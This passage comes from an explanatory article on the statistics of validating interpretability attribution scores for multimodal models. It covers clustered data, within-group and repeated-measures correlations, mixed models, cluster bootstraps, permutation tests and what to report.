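The five variants form two clusters. The two variants with staged latents are poor on both measures, and the other three are good on both. The correlation of 0.98 across all five therefore reflects one difference, between staged and unstaged training, because two clusters always lie along a line. Among the three good variants, the correlation is 0.01. The p-value for all five would be about 0.003, but only if they were independent. One of the three good variants also began as a partly trained copy of the baseline.

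Zhang and colleagues left out each variant in turn to check whether any single one was responsible for the correlation, which never fell below 0.969. This check can't show whether the correlation comes from two clusters of variants, because at least one member of each always remains. Their bootstrap interval of 0.69 to 0.99 comes from simulating new accuracies for the same five variants, so it accounts for chance variation in the 191 questions but not in the choice or training of the variants. They acknowledge that with five points the correlation is descriptive.

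The study also compares the probe with an intervention, which is closer to a test of an attribution score. The researchers added a small amount of noise to the latents and measured the change in V*Bench accuracy, which had a correlation of −0.98 with probe accuracy. This relation also holds within the three good variants, but the effects are tiny. One question is worth 0.52 percentage points, so the five changes in accuracy equal a net −3, −1, 0, +4 and +5 questions.

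### Models and benchmarks in 308 combinations

A much larger sample can have the same weakness. *GEOPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 22 multimodal models on 14 benchmarks, or 308 combinations. These points are grouped by both model and benchmark, so each shares its model with 13 others and its benchmark with 21. GR00T's points are similarly grouped by layer and type of corruption.

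One of their measures, synergy, estimates how much more information the model's internal state contains about the answer when the image and text belong together. They compared it with the accuracy a model loses when a blank image replaces the real one. The Spearman correlation was 0.73 across all 308 combinations, but ranged from 0.13 to 0.91 within single benchmarks.

Treating the 308 points as independent gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.78. For a claim about new models, a better sample size is 22, the number of models. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 at the model level, with an interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.91. Even 22 overstates the number of independent models, because it includes four versions of VLAA-Thinker and three of ViGoRL. For a claim about new benchmarks, the relevant sample size is 14, the number of benchmarks.

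The researchers repeated the analysis without the three ViGoRL models, and the correlation fell to 0.68 across models and 0.67 across combinations. The paper lists 20 models and 340 combinations for this check, but these counts are wrong, because removing three models from 22 leaves 19 models and 266 combinations.

The ViGoRL models influence the intervention results even more. Kim and colleagues amplified the part of the image representation that has no counterpart in the text and measured the gain in accuracy. They then used decision trees to predict the gain from internal measurements across each model's layers, and report a correlation of 0.80 between predicted and actual gains. The published gains average about 30 percentage points for the ViGoRL models and less than 2 for the other 19. A yes/no label for ViGoRL membership would by itself have a correlation of about 0.7 with the gain.

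Cross-validation may not solve this problem. The researchers divided the data into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine, but they do not mention keeping all of a model's results in the same part. If they divided the 308 combinations at random, the trees that predicted each result were usually trained on about 12 of that model's other 13. The trees could then do well by identifying ViGoRL from its internal measurements and predicting a large gain. That would help predict a known model's gain on another benchmark, but it is weak evidence that the measurements can predict an unfamiliar model's gain.

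## Analyses that respect the grouping

Several methods estimate how well scores match effects without treating 800 related points as independent. The table applies them to the earlier example of eight feature pairs, where the correlation is 0.7 for six pairs, 0 for the two position pairs and 0.525 when all eight are pooled. The first row of the table gives the correlation that Janizek and colleagues published for VCR.

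| Analysis | Estimate | 95% interval | What the interval allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation, as published | 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.58 | New points, if all 800 are independent |
| Mean of eight correlations | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.76 | New feature pairs |
| Repeated-measures correlation | 0.525 | 0.47 to 0.57 | New points from the same pairs, if independent |
| Mixed-effects model, average slope | 0.525 | 0.25 to 0.80 | New feature pairs |
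| Bootstrap of whole pairs | 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.70 | New feature pairs |

### One correlation per group

The simplest method is to calculate the correlation within each pair and average the eight results. The average shows how closely the score typically follows the effect within a pair. Sample correlations near 1 vary less than those near 0, and less symmetrically, so statisticians usually convert them to z with Fisher's transformation before averaging.

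In the example, z is 0.867 for six pairs and 0 for two, which gives a mean of 0.650. The standard deviation is 0.401, so the standard error of the mean is 0.401/√8 = 0.142. With only eight values, a 95% interval based on the t distribution extends 2.36 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so the limits for z are 0.315 and 0.986. Converting back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) gives a mean correlation of 0.57 and an interval of 0.30 to 0.76. This interval is more than four times as wide as the one for the published correlation.

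This interval depends only on how much the eight correlations differ. Similar replicates make each pair's correlation noisier, but that noise adds to the differences between the pairs' correlations, so the interval already includes it.

Like the pooled correlation, this mean hides two kinds of pair, so an auditor who relied on it would trust the score too little for colours and too much for positions. A prediction interval for a ninth pair gives a better idea of the risk:

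0.650 ± 2.36 × 0.401 × √(1 + 1/8)

Converted back from z, the range is −0.34 to 0.93. Even this range assumes that the z values follow a bell curve, but they form two clumps.

Researchers can test whether the pairs differ by more than chance with

Q = Σ(n − 3)(z − z̄)²

where n is the number of independent points per pair. If the pairs all had the same true correlation, Q would average 7. With n = 100 it is 109, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. But if the 800 points are worth only 87 independent ones, as in the earlier illustration, n is about 11 and Q is 8.9 (p = 0.26). The correlations alone would then not prove that there are two kinds of pair. The case would rest on outside evidence, such as the trouble that CLIP models have with left and right.

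Each group's correlation also needs the spread of its effects beside it, since no score can follow effects that hardly vary.

### Repeated-measures correlation

Medical researchers often measure the same few patients many times. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations*, discuss 47 paired measurements of acidity (pH) and carbon dioxide pressure from eight patients. The pooled correlation is −0.07 (p = 0.7). To find out whether the two quantities change together within a patient, they subtract the differences between patients:

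r(rm) = Σ(x − x̄g)(y − ȳg) / √[Σ(x − x̄g)² × Σ(y − ȳg)²]

Here x̄g and ȳg are the averages for the patient, or group, to which the point belongs. The result, −0.51, is the within-group correlation from the decomposition of a pooled correlation. It means that a patient's pH tended to fall when their carbon dioxide rose. Calculating it is equivalent to fitting parallel lines, one per patient.

The second part of *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations* (1995) correlates the patients' averages instead and gets 0.09. It warns that the sample size for that correlation is 8, whatever the software reports. A correlation of averages would be of little use for VCR's synthetic features, because the balanced training correlations push every feature's average effect towards zero.

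Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, give the within-group method its current name and provide software for it.

In one of Bakdash and Marusich's examples, 11 people each completed four blocks of a visual search task. Within a person, the correlation between response time and accuracy was −0.41, so slower blocks tended to be less accurate. A trade-off between speed and accuracy would make slower blocks more accurate, so Bakdash and Marusich are wrong to interpret the correlation as one. Across people's averages, the correlation was +0.59. Pooling all 44 blocks gave +0.38 (p = 0.01), which is significant but has the opposite sign to the correlation within a person.

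In the example with eight feature pairs, the repeated-measures correlation is 0.525, the same as the pooled correlation, because the pairs have equal averages. It has N(k − 1) − 1 degrees of freedom, where N is the number of groups and k is the number of points in each. Here that gives 8 × 99 − 1 = 791 degrees of freedom and a confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.57. The method removes differences between the pairs' averages, but it still treats ten replicates of one training set as independent.

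The narrow interval also doesn't account for differences between the pairs' slopes. Bakdash and Marusich write that the coefficient will be near zero when the relation varies widely between participants. That happens if positive and negative slopes cancel, but six pairs at 0.7 and two at 0 still give a coefficient of 0.525. Their optional bootstrap doesn't account for these differences either, because it resamples observations within each participant and always keeps the same participants.

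They also write that applying a different linear transformation to each participant's data leaves the coefficient unchanged. Adding a different constant to each participant's data does leave it unchanged, but multiplying by different constants can change it. In the earlier example of red and striped features with unequal scales, the correlation was 1 within each feature, yet the within-group correlation was 0.38. Researchers who care only about the order within each feature can avoid this problem by dividing each group's scores and effects by their standard deviations before calculating the coefficient.

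### A slope for each group

A mixed-effects model estimates an average relation and how much it varies between groups. For pair j, it is

effect = (a + Aⱼ) + (b + Bⱼ) × score + error

The average intercept is a and the average slope is b. Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the pair's departures from those averages, modeled as random draws from normal distributions. Researchers can add terms for training sets and individual models to avoid treating replicates as independent.

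If every pair's scores and effects have a standard deviation of 1, each slope equals the pair's correlation. The average slope is then 0.525, and the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.324. With a t multiplier, the interval for the average is 0.525 ± 2.36 × 0.324/√8, or 0.25 to 0.80. (Software that uses 1.96 instead would give 0.30 to 0.75.)

The model also moves each pair's slope towards the average, and moves it further when the pair has less data. It would raise the position pairs' slopes from 0 to only about 0.05 with 100 independent points per pair, but to roughly 0.4 with 11. Such adjustments improve predictions when groups vary around a common value, but here they would make a score that fails on position look moderately useful.

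Researchers could give position features their own average slope, but they should then test the model on new position features, because they would have added that slope after seeing which pairs failed. Bakdash and Marusich note that estimating random variation typically takes at least five groups. Eight groups exceed that minimum, but a 95% interval for the standard deviation of the slopes would still run from about 0.21 to 0.66.

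### Resampling whole groups

A bootstrap can account for grouping by drawing whole groups instead of individual points. The researcher draws eight pairs with replacement, includes all 100 of a pair's points each time that pair is drawn, and recalculates the correlation. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, made several edits to each example and used a bootstrap that resampled examples together with all their edits. It used the bootstrap because some of its measures were correlations, and the usual formula for a clustered average doesn't apply to those. It drew 100 bootstrap samples, which is few for a 95% interval because each limit then depends on the two or three most extreme results.

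In the example with eight pairs, the mean correlation in each bootstrap sample depends only on how many position pairs the sample contains. About 10% of the samples contain none and have a mean of 0.70. The interval is 0.31 to 0.70, and its upper limit cannot exceed 0.70 because no pair in the data has a higher correlation.

Clustered standard errors do a similar job with a formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for language-model tests that ask several questions about one passage. With sᵢ for the score on question i, the squared standard error of the average becomes

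SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If questions about one passage tend to be easy or hard together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

For a slope, the researcher replaces each sᵢ − s̄ with the point's centred score times its residual, the part of the effect that the line doesn't explain, and divides by the scores' variance. In the worked example, this raises the standard error from 0.030 to 0.107.

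Even 0.107 is too small, because both methods measure the spread around an average calculated from the same eight groups, which makes the estimated variance 7/8 of what it should be. If the researcher also uses 1.96 instead of 2.36, the interval is about 22% too narrow, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 11% of the time. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites 50 clusters as a usual minimum and false positive rates of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters.

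Corrections for small numbers of clusters exist, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that they still rely on the clusters in the sample, and that no analysis of the sample can estimate the variation between sources if each stratum has only one. VCR's experiment has this problem because it has one training set for each combination of feature pair and training correlation. No reanalysis of the 800 points can separate the effect of a training correlation from the chance peculiarities of its training set, unless the researcher assumes a pattern across the five correlations, such as a straight line.

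A Bayesian model is another option for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that intervals based on clustered standard errors fail on small evaluations, and highlights a Bayesian method that models the clusters. Such a model still needs an assumption about how much unseen groups vary, and with eight groups that assumption can noticeably affect the results.

### Shuffling the right unit

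A permutation test estimates how often a correlation as strong as the observed one would arise if the scores had no relation to the effects. The researcher shuffles the scores many times, recalculates the correlation each time, and counts how often it is at least as strong as the observed one. The shuffle must keep together any points that share a source.

Shuffling all 800 scores separately breaks up the replicates, so the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of only about 0.035 and almost any real dataset looks significant. To test whether the score follows training, a researcher can instead shuffle the five training conditions within each pair, keeping together all ten models in a condition and both features of each model. One pair has 5! = 120 possible orders, so its smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/120, or 0.008. All eight pairs together have 120⁸ orders, which is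 more than enough for any usual significance threshold.

Swapping whole pairs would instead test whether the scores are specific to a feature. If the researcher matched the scores for red and green with the effects for squares and circles, the correlation would often stay high, because both pairs went through the same five training correlations.

For a claim about new features, the researcher can randomly reverse the sign of each pair's correlation. Eight pairs have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. In the example, 8 of these combinations give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed mean, so p = 8/256 ≈ 0.03. This test assumes only that each pair's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative if the score were useless.

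Xie and Al-Moubayed used a related test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to compare local and global SHAP scores, with one difference per sentence. Sentences are a suitable unit for a claim about new sentences, but all 100 tests used the same pool of features, so even a p-value of 10⁻¹⁵ is little evidence about other features. They also applied the test to correlations from ten random draws of features, all from one pool of 116. More draws would have lowered the p-value without adding any features to the pool.

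### Controls for a correlation

Even when a correlation holds under all these methods, something simpler than the attribution score may explain it. Researchers should therefore calculate the same correlation for a score that doesn't use the model's internals, such as the CLIP-only baseline, and compare the two correlations within each group.

Suppose the baseline has a correlation of 0.75 in the six successful pairs and 0 in the other two. Its interval would be 0.34 to 0.80, which overlaps almost entirely with VCR's 0.30 to 0.76. But the baseline does better in six pairs and worse in none, and the interval for the mean difference in z, 0.04 to 0.12, excludes zero. Miller recommends paired comparisons for the same reason. Two models tend to score low on the same questions, and subtracting their scores removes that shared variation.

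**Partial correlation** removes the part of a relation that a third quantity can explain. With x for the score, y for the effect and c for the control, it is

r(xy·c) = (r(xy) − r(xc) × r(yc)) / √[(1 − r(xc)²)(1 − r(yc)²)]

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, the effects of removing edits in Gemma had a median correlation of 0.58 with the score and 0.36 with the edit's size. If one response had those two values and a correlation of 0.5 between score and size, the partial correlation between score and effect, controlling for size, would be 0.40/0.81 = 0.50, so most of the relation would remain.

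Xie and Al-Moubayed used a partial rank correlation to check whether local SHAP scores merely reflect how active a feature is. In this test, the scores lost their advantage in predicting the size of effects but kept their advantage in predicting direction. The advantage in predicting size also disappeared when the researchers excluded inactive features.

A partial correlation can also remove too much. A strongly active feature may have a large effect because it is active, and a good score should reflect that. Researchers should report the correlation with and without the control. (The repeated-measures correlation is itself a partial correlation, with group membership as the control.)

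The slope of effect against score shows whether the scores have the right magnitude, which a correlation cannot show. Suppose the effect rises by 2 per unit of score for red, but by only 0.2 for striped. Both correlations could be 0.9, yet a score of 0.2 would correspond to an effect of 0.4 for red and 0.04 for striped. Attribution patching estimates the effect itself, so its slope should be 1 and its intercept 0. Noise in the scores flattens the slope. If only half of the scores' variance is real, the expected slope is half the true one.

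Correction for multiple tests matters when researchers test each group separately. With eight independent tests at the 5% level and no real relations, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.05/8 = 0.00625. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × rank/m, and counts that result and all those before it as significant.

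The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections can give opposite results. With 11 independent points per pair, a correlation of 0.7 has a p-value of about 0.017. At that p-value, none of the six successful pairs would pass Bonferroni, but all six would pass Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.017 is below 0.05 × 6/8 = 0.0375. Xie and Al-Moubayed applied Benjamini–Hochberg to their analysis of all 116 features, where 4 of 8 tests remained significant for the linear probe and 2 of 7 for the nonlinear one. None remained significant in their repeated draws of 20 features.

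### The case for pooling

Small groups give imprecise estimates. For ten replicates of one condition, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of −0.19 to 0.86, even if the replicates are independent. Researchers can't judge VCR from 80 separate correlations this imprecise, so they have to combine them. If the relation is the same in every group, fitting a single slope to all the data is the most precise way to estimate it.

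A single number is also useful for comparing methods. Janizek and colleagues tested two scores on eight pairs in four settings, which gives 64 correlations. Readers need a summary of these, and a pooled correlation is easy to calculate and reproduce.

The strongest argument concerns claims about the tested set alone. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from NIST, the US standards institute, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different calculations of uncertainty. Similarly, 0.53 correctly describes the recorded scores and effects of the 400 fine-tuned models, however they are grouped. A developer comparing two versions of VCR on exactly this test could reasonably use it.

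The p-value is harder to defend, because it concerns data beyond the 800 points. The pooled correlation also summarises the tested set poorly when the groups differ as much as colours and positions do. Publishing it alongside the eight separate correlations would keep its advantages with almost no downside.

### What to report

Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. A validation of attribution scores has more than these two levels, and readers need the count at each. The table shows what a report could contain. Its numerical results use the invented correlations, and the rest comes from the actual design of the VCR experiment.

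| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The score follows the effects of new visual features |
| Counts at every level | 800 points, 400 models, 40 training sets, 8 feature pairs, 1 model family |
| Results for each group | Correlation, slope, and spread of scores and effects for all 8 pairs |
| Average and its interval | 0.57 (0.30 to 0.76), with feature pairs as the unit |
| Range for a new group | −0.34 to 0.93 |
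| Baseline | CLIP-only score on the same pairs, with the paired difference |
| Choices made after seeing results | Four replacement words; position pairs left out of the shifted test |

A scatter plot with a different colour for each group would show much of this at a glance, including outliers and curved relations that coefficients don't show. Janizek and colleagues published such detail for two of their eight pairs and a summary chart for all of them.

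Software for these analyses is available. Bakdash and Marusich offer an R package, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, implements methods that its documentation describes as decades old. The most useful thing researchers can publish is the data, with one row per point and columns for the feature, pair, training correlation, training set, replicate, score and effect. For VCR, a file of 800 rows would let any reader calculate the correlations within pairs, within training conditions and between them.
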